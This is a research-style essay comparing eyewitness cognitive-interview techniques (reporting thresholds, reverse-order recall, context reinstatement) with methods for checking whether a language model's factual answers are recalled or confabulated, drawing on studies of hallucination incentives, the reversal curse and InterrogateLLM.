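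"Please do not edit anything out of your report" sounds like a request to lower the threshold for reporting a detail. A lower threshold can recover real memories, because witnesses sometimes omit a true detail that came to mind but that they wrongly judged incorrect (Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith, 2005). It would also let in more errors. The pooled studies did find slightly more errors, so the early experiments can't rule out that the instruction lowered the threshold.

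The last column of the table suggests a better test. If an interview only lowers witnesses' threshold for reporting a detail, and their confidence at least somewhat predicts accuracy, the extra details should be clearly less accurate than those they would have reported anyway.

Fontaine (2016), in *Narrative Recall in an Investigative Interview*, found no earlier study that tested "report everything" separately from the other memory instructions. In her experiment, 192 people described a film, half of them after an instruction to report in detail. The instruction raised the average number of correct details from about 80 to 106 and the number of errors from 7.0 to 9.2. About 92 percent of the extra details were therefore correct, the same share as in the shorter reports. The longer reports were also more specific.

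A lower confidence threshold alone would not produce this pattern, but better memory search would. Witnesses may also leave out details they are sure of because the details seem unimportant or because they assume the interviewer already knows them. Reporting those details would produce the same pattern, since they would be as accurate as the rest. Geiselman and Fisher aimed the instruction at this habit, so it may work by changing what witnesses think is worth mentioning, with little effect on how sure they need to be.

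Older laboratory work also counts against the threshold explanation. According to Koriat and Goldsmith's review, pressing people to write down more words from a studied list mostly adds wrong words, whereas the cognitive interview produces a large gain in correct details with few extra errors.

The evidence is more mixed for the self-administered interview, a booklet that witnesses fill in when the police can't interview everyone promptly. It includes the instructions to report everything and to reinstate the context. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues) pooled 17 comparisons with other kinds of first account, mostly free recall. Witnesses who used the booklet gave about 23 more correct details (d = 0.99) and 3.3 more wrong ones (d = 0.75). Accuracy fell by about two percentage points, because roughly 87 percent of the extra details were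 correct, against about 91 percent of the details in the comparison accounts.

Horry and colleagues think a lower threshold may be responsible. They also consider a change in grain size, the precision of an answer. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) had extended the two-step model to cover this, because a person who is unsure can give a vaguer answer instead of none. A witness can write "a light silver car" instead of "a light-coloured car" without remembering anything new, but the more precise answer is more likely to be wrong.

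The follow-up accounts are harder to explain by the threshold. Witnesses who had filled in the booklet later gave more correct details than those who had not (d = 0.56), and their accounts were about three percentage points more accurate. Lowering the threshold should not raise both. Early recall may have protected the memory, though the booklet may also have taught witnesses what a full account looks like. (Two of the review's authors developed the booklet.)

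One experiment does suggest that the cognitive interview itself lowers witnesses' threshold for reporting. Fontaine reports that Allwood, Ask and Granhag (2005) asked witnesses two weeks later how confident they were in their own statements. Confidence distinguished correct statements from incorrect ones less well among witnesses who had been given a cognitive interview, and the researchers suggested that these witnesses had reported things they would otherwise have withheld. Fontaine suspects that the difference arose because their statements were more specific. A lower threshold probably contributes to the cognitive interview's results, but the accuracy of the extra details makes it unlikely to be the main cause.

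### Questions that have no answer

In Fontaine's experiment, witnesses made about eight errors whether or not they were told not to guess. The instruction should have raised the threshold, but it did not, perhaps because people who tell a story in their own words already leave out most of their guesses.

Direct questions are riskier because each one prompts the witness for an answer, even if the witness doesn't have one. In *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) showed 54 students a video of a burglary and asked ten questions about things in it and ten about things that weren't. One question of the second kind was where the robbers said they were going afterwards. Any place a student named had to be a confabulation, just as any details a model gives about an invented person must be.

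Half of the students had two to four minutes of training before the questions. They learned to think about what they were being asked, search for more than one possible answer, consider where each answer had come from, weigh their confidence and choose the best one. The trained students made fewer errors on the unanswerable questions and more often said that what they were asked about was not in the video. They did no worse on the answerable questions.

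Scoboria and colleagues summed this up by dividing the rate of correct answers to answerable questions by the rate of false answers to unanswerable ones, a measure closely related to the diagnostic ratio. On a logarithmic scale, it averaged 0.89 with training and 0.41 without. They then simply warned another group that some questions might not have an answer. These students answered fewer questions, but the measure did not improve (0.47, against 0.53 without the warning). Unlike the warning, the training made students better at telling which answers to give. Both experiments were small.

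"I don't know" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the witness has forgotten or that there was nothing to see. Scoboria and colleagues summarise earlier work in which encouraging "don't know" responses led people to avoid more of the unanswerable questions, and explaining what the response meant led them to reject more of those questions outright. An interviewer who asks a model about an invented botanist faces the same ambiguity, since "I don't know her birthday" leaves open whether she existed.

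### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both phases of training encourage models to answer when they don't know. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Their argument about pre-training starts from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every statement. Someone could therefore use it to sort true statements from false ones, by calling a statement true if its probability is above a certain level. For birthdays this sorting often fails, because nothing about a name indicates the date. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between the two kinds of mistake:

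$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

The approximation is close when there are far more possible falsehoods than truths (364 wrong dates for each right birthday) and when the model's probabilities are about right overall, as pre-training tends to make them. So if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen exactly once is a standard statistical estimate of the share never seen. Perfectly accurate training text would not prevent these errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid them, but it would predict text very badly.

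Post-training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They checked ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but it might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood.

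Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and to state the confidence level $t$ in the question. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, with a one in ten chance of being right. The guesser ends up with 64 correct answers and 36 falsehoods.

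| Stated confidence level $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −260 | 60 |

(Kalai and colleagues list the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The guesser scores higher only under the usual grading, shown in the top row.

By the same formula, the best thresholds in the Haifa experiment were 0.50 for a one-shekel penalty and 0.91 for a ten-shekel penalty. The students' actual thresholds were 0.61 and 0.84, so they raised their threshold when the penalty was higher, but by less than would have been best.

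*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies another pressure besides test scores, which is the human ratings that developers use in post-training. Raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds a proof that no model can match the truth on every possible input, but this limit does not stop a model from abstaining.

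Kalai and colleagues base their case against the grading rules on incentives. They did not train one model under both rules and compare the results, so they leave open how much of the guessing would disappear. Changing the rules might still help, because models seem to have some basis for applying a confidence threshold. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers they rate as 70 percent likely are right. Interviews, however, need open questions, which give the model no list of options to spread the probability over.

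### Setting a model's threshold

A model may still guess when asked not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This is a single example from May 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, but it shows that an interviewer can't assume a model has followed an instruction not to guess.

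Stating a penalty is more promising because it moved the students' thresholds and gives the model a definite threshold. Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would respond properly. An interviewer can check by asking the same questions with $t$ set at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As $t$ rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those answers right.

Telling a model to "list everything, even partial information" probably lowers its threshold for reporting an item, because a longer list needs more items and the model can always generate another. But chatbots also leave out facts they would get right, because post-training has taught them to keep many answers short. The instruction could therefore bring out both stored facts and confabulations. Going by Fontaine's figures, one way to tell which dominates is to check the accuracy of only the items that appear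 in the long list but not in the short one.

### Comparing interviews at the same threshold

A change in the threshold for answering can make a useless technique look diagnostic. Suppose an interviewer asks a model for some facts, then asks again from another perspective and adds "only answer if you are sure". The model will drop answers it is less sure of in the second round, and more of them will be confabulated than stored. The diagnostic ratio will be above 1 because of the added sentence, even if the change of perspective did nothing.

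The simplest precaution is to give the same instructions about guessing in every version of the interview. This is not quite enough, because a new style of question may make the model more willing to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith had people answer every question and rate their confidence, then calculated how many correct answers the report would contain, and how accurate it would be, at every possible confidence threshold. Two methods can then be compared by their curves across all thresholds. *No Special K!* (2007) proposes a different statistical model of the same decisions and also collects best guesses for the questions that people skipped.

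Models are easier to test this way than people because a model can take each round in a fresh context window, so the forced answers can't influence the free ones. When Koriat and Goldsmith reversed the order of the rounds, students who were free to skip from the start used an average threshold of 0.56, compared with 0.75 for those who had first been forced to answer.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions when asked plainly and gets 40 right. With a new interview technique it answers 80 and gets 56 right. The technique has produced 16 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones, either because the model recalls more or because it might have a lower threshold for answering. The interviewer can tell which by making the model answer all 100 questions under both methods. If it gets 60 right each time, the technique has brought out no additional knowledge. If it gets 60 right when asked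 plainly and 70 with the technique, the threshold can't be the reason, because the model had no option to abstain.

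## Changing the order of recall

Telling a story backwards can change what a witness remembers and how well the witness holds back doubtful details. Geiselman and Fisher hoped it would help witnesses recall more correct details, but later experiments mostly don't support this. Language models also have trouble with reversals, though for a quite different reason, and this limits what an interviewer can conclude when a model fails a reversed question.

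### Scripts and neighbouring memories

Geiselman and Fisher wanted backward recall to stop witnesses filling in their account of a crime with details from similar ones. Psychologists call a person's expectations about what happens in a familiar kind of event, and in what order, a script. People have scripts even for crimes they have never seen. When Dando and Ormerod asked 100 students what typically happens when someone steals a mobile phone, 82 percent mentioned the robber pushing or grabbing the victim, and 80 percent the robber running away. Scripts run forwards, so starting from the end should make them harder to follow. It should also help the witness notice things that no script contains, such as a robber's dog.

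Other memory research suggests, by contrast, that an instruction to go backwards could make people remember less. In a model of memory by Polyn, Norman and Kahana (2009), moments that a person experiences close together become linked, and recalling one helps to bring back its neighbours. People may rely on these links when they tell a story in their own way. The prediction is uncertain, because someone who goes back one step at a time still moves between neighbouring moments.

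### The phone robbery experiment

Dando and Ormerod tested the two predictions against each other. They made an 80-second film of a phone robbery with ten actions from the students' script and ten that none of the 100 students had mentioned, such as the robber dropping a phone and the dog chasing a passing car. Another 54 students watched it, and 48 hours later Dando interviewed each of them and asked for two accounts. In free recall, witnesses told the story in any order. In reverse-order recall, they began with the last thing they remembered, and Dando kept asking what had happened just before that.

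The table gives the average number of details per witness. The second account counts only details that were missing from the first.

| Order of the two accounts | Correct, first account | Confabulated, first account | New correct, second account | New confabulated, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, then free | 38.6 | 0.12 | 10.4 | 0.11 |
| Free, then reverse | 34.5 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.57 |
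| Reverse, then free | 29.0 | 1.22 | 13.2 | 0.22 |

Witnesses who started in reverse order gave fewer correct details and about ten times as many confabulations, though still only about one each. Their reports were 93 percent correct, compared with 98 percent for witnesses who told the story freely twice. Free recall afterwards did not make up for the lost details. Witnesses who used reverse order in either attempt ended up with about 39 to 42 correct details, compared with 49 for those who never used it.

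Reverse order also did poorly as a follow-up, which is how the cognitive interview uses it. After one free account, a second free account added 10.4 correct details, and about 94 percent of the new details were right. A reverse-order account added 4.2 correct details, and only about 82 percent of the new details were right.

The technique did make witnesses rely less on the script, but not in a useful way. In their first account, witnesses who recalled the film backwards mentioned 5.5 of the ten scripted actions, while the other two groups mentioned 7.1 and 7.7. They didn't mention more of the unscripted actions either. All ten scripted actions were in the film, so the witnesses were leaving out true details, and the experiment couldn't directly test whether backward recall stops people adding typical actions that never took place. The rise in confabulations is not encouraging, though.

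Dando and Ormerod suspect that the effort of reversing a story makes witnesses worse at holding back details they would normally recognise as false. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong hat colour, did not increase, which fits this explanation because witnesses believe those errors and wouldn't hold them back anyway. But a lower threshold for reporting can't be the whole explanation, because it should have led witnesses to report more correct details too, and they reported about ten fewer.

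### Later studies and a better second attempt

*When help becomes hindrance* (Dando, Ormerod and colleagues, 2011) describes the same pattern and advises interviewers to use reverse order only after free recall is exhausted. Its summary of the results is so close to the 2009 one that it is safer not to count the paper as an independent replication.

Other findings are mixed. Dando and Ormerod list two older studies in which reverse order brought out extra details and one from 2005 in which it increased errors. *An Empirical Test of the 'Mnemonic Components' of the Cognitive Interview*, by Memon, Cronin and colleagues, tested the instructions separately on adults and children who had seen a staged event, and found that reverse order did no better than an instruction to try harder.

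The best result for the technique comes from Bensi and colleagues (2011). *Enhancing the Cognitive Interview with an alternative procedure to witness-compatible questioning* (Paulo, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2017) reports that they found a second account in reverse order worked better than a second free account with extra encouragement.

In 2016 Paulo, Albuquerque and Bull asked witnesses to organise their second account by category: people, objects, locations, actions, conversations and sounds. These witnesses recalled substantially more than those who went backwards, and just as accurately. In the 2017 experiment, 44 students watched a bank robbery. An interview that used categories and dropped both reverse order and the change of perspective produced more correct details and fewer confabulations than the full cognitive interview. Paulo and colleagues credit most of the extra correct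 details to the categories, and think that dropping the two instructions may even have lost a few details late in the interview. These results support Geiselman and Fisher's principle that a new route can reach memories an old one missed. Going backwards seems to be one of the weaker routes, and a tiring one. Wylie (2019), in *Assessing Cognitive Interview Mnemonics and Their Effectiveness with Non-Native English Speakers*, also describes reverse recall as mentally demanding, and adds that little research has looked at which instructions produce the cognitive interview's overall benefit.

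We can't calculate a diagnostic ratio from the phone robbery experiment. Dando and Ormerod scored each detail when a witness first mentioned it and ignored consistent repetitions, so their figures don't show whether witnesses repeated true details more often than confabulated ones when the order of recall changed.

### What "order" means for a language model

An interviewer can change the order of three things when questioning a model. The first is the direction of a relation, as when the interviewer names the Boardwalk and asks which band first played there. The second is the sequence of a narrative, as when the interviewer gives a line of a song and asks for the one before it. The third is the order of the questions, which determines what is already in the context window when the model answers each one. Only reordering a narrative corresponds to what witnesses do, but most of the research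 concerns the direction of a relation.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed how badly models of that time handled reversed relations. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, always putting the description before the name. They wrote 30 versions of each sentence so that the model would learn the fact and not just the wording. The model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when a question gave the description, but it was right only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name and asked for the description.

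They also trained models on facts with the name first. When later prompted with the description, the models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders.

The failure follows from how pre-training works. For a sentence that links $A$ to $B$ through a relation $r$, training reduces the quantity

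$$-\log p(A) \;-\; \log p(r \mid A) \;-\; \log p(B \mid A, r)$$

Each term rewards the model for predicting a piece of the sentence from the pieces before it, so no term rewards it for predicting $A$ from $B$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about $B$ to the model's representation of $A$, while nothing causes it to add information about $A$ to the representation of $B$.

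In principle, a model could still work backwards using Bayes' rule, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, point out:

$$p(A \mid B) \;\propto\; p(B \mid A)\, p(A)$$

The model can calculate the right-hand side for any particular $A$, but to find the best one it would have to try every possible $A$, and there are far too many.

How well models handle reversals depends on how they are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama, which learns by predicting the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language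 Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) modified the training examples and raised a small model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to 50 percent.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Next-token training left reversal accuracy near zero, while the other two methods raised it to between 17 and 100 percent, depending on the method and the data. But when training never hid $A$, the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and accuracy fell back to zero on every dataset where the researchers could run this test.

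Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier had trouble distinguishing these pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The researchers conclude that these models store the two directions as separate entries. Their classifier could detect only linear patterns, and their largest model had four billion parameters, so the conclusion may not hold for much larger models.

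### Reversed questions about real facts

Real facts are less one-sided than invented ones, because a large body of text often states them in both orders. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the 1,573 parents it had identified and asked for the child, it succeeded in only 33 percent of cases, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked for her son. Llama models showed the same imbalance even without post-training, which may have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals.

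*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Looking only at encoded facts could exaggerate the gap, because the tests for encoding ask for the same item as the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all the facts, encoded or not, and reversed questions were still much harder.

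The disadvantage disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Nine models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models hold the association in both directions but can't retrieve it in one of them.

Bayes' rule suggests another explanation. A model given the Boardwalk and only four bands to choose from could check where each band first played, using just the forward fact. If so, doing well on multiple choice doesn't show that the weights link the Boardwalk to Oasis. The separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found make this explanation more plausible. A failed reversal might then be a recall failure only in the sense that the fact is encoded in the other direction, with no reverse entry to recall.

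Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, because it added 19 points on reversed questions and only 12 on direct ones. Both explanations fit this result. Thinking may help a model retrieve an entry it already has, or it may let the model list Manchester bands and check each one. Thinking did not narrow the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 models.

### The line before

Nwadike and colleagues ran a test closer to telling a story backwards. GPT-4 could continue the American national anthem after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But models often failed when asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", although both questions involve the same two lines. One wrong answer was a line from earlier in the same verse. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

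Nwadike and colleagues used a two-step prompt that first asked the model for the lines surrounding a given line, then had it pick out the one before it. This worked on every text they tried with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, from a set of about 50 well-known poems, speeches and nursery rhymes.

They explain the first step by saying that repeated phrases, such as a song's title, lead the model back to an earlier point in the text, from which it can recite forwards. They demonstrated this in a tiny model trained on short number sequences, but not in the large models. By the second step, both lines are in the context window, so the model only has to read off which comes first.

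The anthem is a clear case of a model giving a wrong answer about something it has stored. It also suggests that asking for events in reverse order would work differently on a model than on a witness. A model that thinks before it answers can generate the whole story forwards, following the usual script, and then reverse it. The reversed version would then contain the same typical but false steps.

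The order of questions matters for a similar reason. Berglund and colleagues note that models can easily reverse a statement that is in their context window. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Oasis first played at the Haçienda. If the interviewer then asks, in the same conversation, which band first played at the Haçienda, the model can take "Oasis" from its previous answer. Stored and confabulated answers would both pass the reversal test nearly every time, giving a diagnostic ratio of about 1, so the interviewer has to ask the reversed question in a fresh context window.

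### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) turns reversal into an automatic check, inspired by repeated police interviews. The model first sees a few example questions with their answers, then answers a new question, such as who acted in a certain film. The software then puts each example's answer before its question, adds the model's new answer, and has a model produce the matching question. It repeats this step five times at rising temperatures.

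A separate program converts the original question $Q$ and each reconstruction $Q^*_k$ into lists of numbers, $v(Q)$ and $v(Q^*_k)$, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The score is their average similarity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(v(Q),\, v(Q^*_k)\big)$$

A score below 0.91 marks the answer as a hallucination. The idea is that an invented cast list will lead back to some other film.

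The tests covered the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, now long out of date, got many answers wrong. The smaller Llama 2 failed on 87 percent of the films.

The table shows how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column is for SelfCheckGPT, a rival method that repeats the original question several times and checks whether the new answers support the first.

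| Model that answered | Task | Same model rebuilds the question | Three models rebuild it | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2 7B | Films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2 7B | Books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B | Films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama 2 13B | Books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

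Yehuda and colleagues describe the improvement over other methods as sizeable, but for the Llama models, most of it comes from adding other models. When a Llama model rebuilt its own questions, it did about as well as SelfCheckGPT, and slightly worse in one case. When only one model is available, the improvement is therefore smaller than in the best reported results.

When three models rebuilt the question, the method classified 81 percent of the smaller Llama 2's answers about films correctly, averaged over right and wrong answers. If it was equally accurate on both, it would accept 81 percent of right answers and 19 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.3. Under the same assumption, the ratio is about 2 for GPT-3 checking its own answers about books. These ratios compare right answers with wrong ones, so they only approximate how well the method separates stored answers from confabulated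 ones.

Yehuda and colleagues found that the method fails on three kinds of answer. Some answers fit many questions, so even a correct one may not lead back to the original question. For example, thousands of people were born in 1874. Other answers are mostly right, such as a cast list with one invented actor, which still identifies the film. In the most troublesome cases, a model makes up an answer and then rebuilds the original question from it. Using several models reduced this problem.

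When Calderon and colleagues reversed their questions, some could have had several correct answers. Many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so they also had to name the director. A later check removed almost a third of the remaining facts because the original and reversed questions did not make a valid pair or were too easy. Many facts an interviewer wants to test may not have a clean reverse question.

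### How much a failed reversal reveals

Suppose GPT-5 answers a direct question without thinking, and an interviewer then asks the reversed question in a fresh window. The 74 percent figure is a rough survival rate for stored answers. It covers all encoded facts, including some that GPT-5 also missed when asked directly. For the facts it got right when asked directly, the published percentages imply a rate of about 78 percent. The survival rate for confabulated answers is purely an assumption, so the table shows three possible values. As before, it starts with 140 stored answers and 60 confabulated ones.

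| Assumed survival of confabulated answers | Diagnostic ratio | Share of surviving answers that are stored | Share of failed answers that are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37 | 99% | 38% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 95% | 40% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 85% | 46% |

Passing the reversed question can be strong evidence that an answer is stored, if confabulated answers rarely pass. Failing is much weaker evidence of the opposite. Even in the top row, more than a third of the answers that fail are stored. If $c$ is the share of confabulated answers that survive, a failure multiplies the odds of confabulation by

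$$\frac{1-c}{1-0.74} \;\le\; \frac{1}{0.26} \approx 3.8$$

The limit holds however rarely confabulated answers survive, because it depends only on how often stored answers fail.

Even with a factor of 3.8, most answers that fail the reversed question will be stored ones if the model seldom confabulates. If 190 of 200 answers are stored and 10 percent of the confabulated ones survive, about 49 stored answers and 9 confabulated ones fail. An interviewer who discarded every failure would be discarding stored answers about five times in six. With GPT-4 and the celebrities' parents, where only 33 percent of answers survived, the factor is at most 1.5. With Berglund and colleagues' invented composers, where almost nothing the model had learned survived reversal, a failure is no evidence of confabulation.

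Thinking makes failure on a reversed question more informative. It raised GPT-5's recall on these questions to about 93 percent of encoded facts, which puts the limit at around 14. But thinking may also help confabulated answers pass the test. A model that guessed a Manchester club for a Manchester band can reason back from the club to the band.

Fame probably distorts the test as well. If a model invents a first venue for Oasis, the answer may still pass, because few Manchester bands are as well known and the model may answer "Oasis" to the reversed question anyway. If it correctly recalls where an obscure band first played, the answer may fail because the model names a more famous band when the question is reversed.

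## Reinstating the original context

The first instruction in a cognitive interview is to recall the context of the event, such as the room, the weather, the smells and the witness's mood. These details serve as extra cues, whereas a reversed question uses one half of a fact to cue the other. It is less obvious what counts as the context of a fact in a language model. Researchers have tried options such as related facts, the first letters of the answer and even meaningless filler, and all of these can help.

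### Why a matching cue should help

The instruction is based on encoding specificity, a principle that Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out in 1973. A cue helps to the extent that it matches what the person stored at the time, including the setting and how the person understood the event. Someone who heard a radio report about a traffic jam may later recall the word "jam" when given the cue "motorway" but not when given "strawberry", even though strawberries are usually much more closely associated with jam.

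The principle doesn't specify how much of the setting a person stores. A witness who never noticed the weather won't remember more by thinking about it, and after a real crime nobody can check what the witness noticed. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by controlling where people learn something and where they recall it.

### The divers

The best-known experiment of this kind took place near Oban in Scotland. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, had divers listen to lists of 36 words on land or underwater. About four minutes later, the divers wrote down the words they remembered, either in the same environment or in the other one. All 16 divers did all four combinations. Vaia's *Cue dependent forgetting* gives the average number of words they recalled:

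| | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Divers remembered almost 50% more words when they were tested in the environment where they had learned them. The disruption of getting in or out of the water probably didn't cause this difference. In a follow-up experiment, divers who learned the words on land, went into the water and came back out before the test did about as well as divers who had stayed on land.

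Textbooks have repeated this result for decades, but nobody had published a replication before Murre tried one with 16 divers in Amsterdam, described in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory* (2021). He found no advantage for recalling words where the divers had learned them, and they recalled words learned underwater better on land. In *Addendum to* (2022), Murre corrected his statistical analysis and found that the effect of the recall environment did depend on where the divers had learned the words, but the pattern still didn't match the original experiment's.

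The replication had problems of its own. Murre used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, while most of the original divers went down about seven metres in cold open water. A television crew was also filming. The divers heard all four lists within about an hour and a half instead of over four days, so the earlier lists may have interfered with the later ones. One failed replication under these conditions is weak evidence against context effects in general.

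The original effect in divers looks unusually large. Murre calculates that it was at least d = 2.7, partly because the study compared each diver with himself or herself, which removes differences between people. The usual effect of physical surroundings on free recall is about d = 0.25, which means the average person tested in the original setting would do better than only about 60 percent of people tested elsewhere. Asking witnesses to imagine the scene is unlikely to help more than taking them back to it, unless imagining also restores something the place alone does not, such as what they were thinking.

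### How much reinstatement contributes to the interview

Psychologists often credit context reinstatement with much of the cognitive interview's benefit. Milne and Bull tested this in *Back to basics* (2002) by showing a video of an accident to 125 undergraduates and children aged five to nine. Two days later, each person received either one of the four memory instructions, a combination of "report everything" and context reinstatement, or just a request to try again.

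None of the four instructions alone did better than "try again", and age did not affect how well they worked. The combination produced more correct details than any single instruction, which supports using reinstatement as part of a pair. One possible reason is that thinking back to the scene brings minor details to mind, but witnesses leave them out unless the interviewer has said that minor details matter.

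The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of reinstatement alone. With about 21 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was around d = 0.9 or larger. In *An empirical test of the 'mnemonics components' of the Cognitive Interview*, Memon, Cronin and colleagues also found no significant differences between the separate instructions.

In *Drawing to Remember*, Dando (2013) did find a benefit in an experiment with 51 people over 65. Two actors interrupted a lecture with a dispute about a room booking, and the interviews took place two days later. People given the standard reinstatement instructions recalled an average of 31.9 correct details, compared with 26.8 for people given no help. Older people may depend more on cues, so the result may not apply to witnesses in general.

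### Whose cues work better

The standard instructions have an obvious weakness because the interviewer didn't witness the event. In Dando's experiment, the interviewer read out more than 20 prompts with ten-second pauses, asking people to think about their journey, the weather, the windows, the doors and who was sitting next to them. Some of these prompts would match a particular person's memory and others would only distract them. If encoding specificity is right, cues that come from the witness should match better.

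Dando tested this by giving another group pencils and paper and asking them to draw "whatever reminds you about what happened" before they gave their account. Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, repeated the comparison with 149 younger adults who had watched a 56-second film of a shop robbery. They added a group who, instead of drawing, said aloud the first word that came to mind about the film, several times. The table gives the average number of details per person, with accuracy calculated from those averages.

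| Experiment | Source of the cues | Correct | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No cues | 26.82 | 4.98 | 1.79 | 80% |
| 2013 | Interviewer's instructions | 31.88 | 5.35 | 1.65 | 82% |
| 2013 | Witness's sketch | 40.59 | 3.12 | 1.62 | 90% |
| 2026 | Interviewer's instructions | 20.20 | 2.29 | 1.50 | 84% |
| 2026 | Witness's spoken words | 22.40 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 88% |
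| 2026 | Witness's sketch | 25.40 | 1.71 | 0.80 | 91% |

Sketching produced more correct details and fewer errors in both experiments. Its effect on confabulation is less clear. In the 2013 experiment, total confabulations hardly differed, although people who sketched confabulated less in their opening account. In the 2026 experiment, sketching roughly halved the number of confabulations, while spoken words barely changed it. The 2026 paper's results section reports a statistically significant difference in confabulations, but its discussion calls the difference non-significant. Dando, Gabbert and Hope (2020), in *Supporting older eyewitnesses' episodic memory*, also found less confabulation with sketching, among 134 older witnesses. Even the largest reduction was less than one invented detail per person. Dando was involved in all three experiments. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate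 Recall*, a review, rates sketching as roughly equal to the standard instructions in accuracy and the amount of accurate information.

A difference in how willing people were to report uncertain memories probably doesn't explain the result, since the interviewers told every group not to guess. A more serious problem is that drawing an event is itself an attempt to recall it. People who sketched had unlimited time to go over the event before giving their account, so they may have benefited from the extra attempt rather than from better cues. Nobody analysed how well the sketches or words matched what people had stored in memory, which Dando and colleagues recommend as a next step.

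### Facts that the model recalls for itself

A model that thinks before answering also produces its own cues. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with simple factual questions that need no step-by-step reasoning. Their detailed experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose thinking they could switch on or off, and two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a collection of difficult factual questions. For the other, they chose types of question from EntityQuestions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book.

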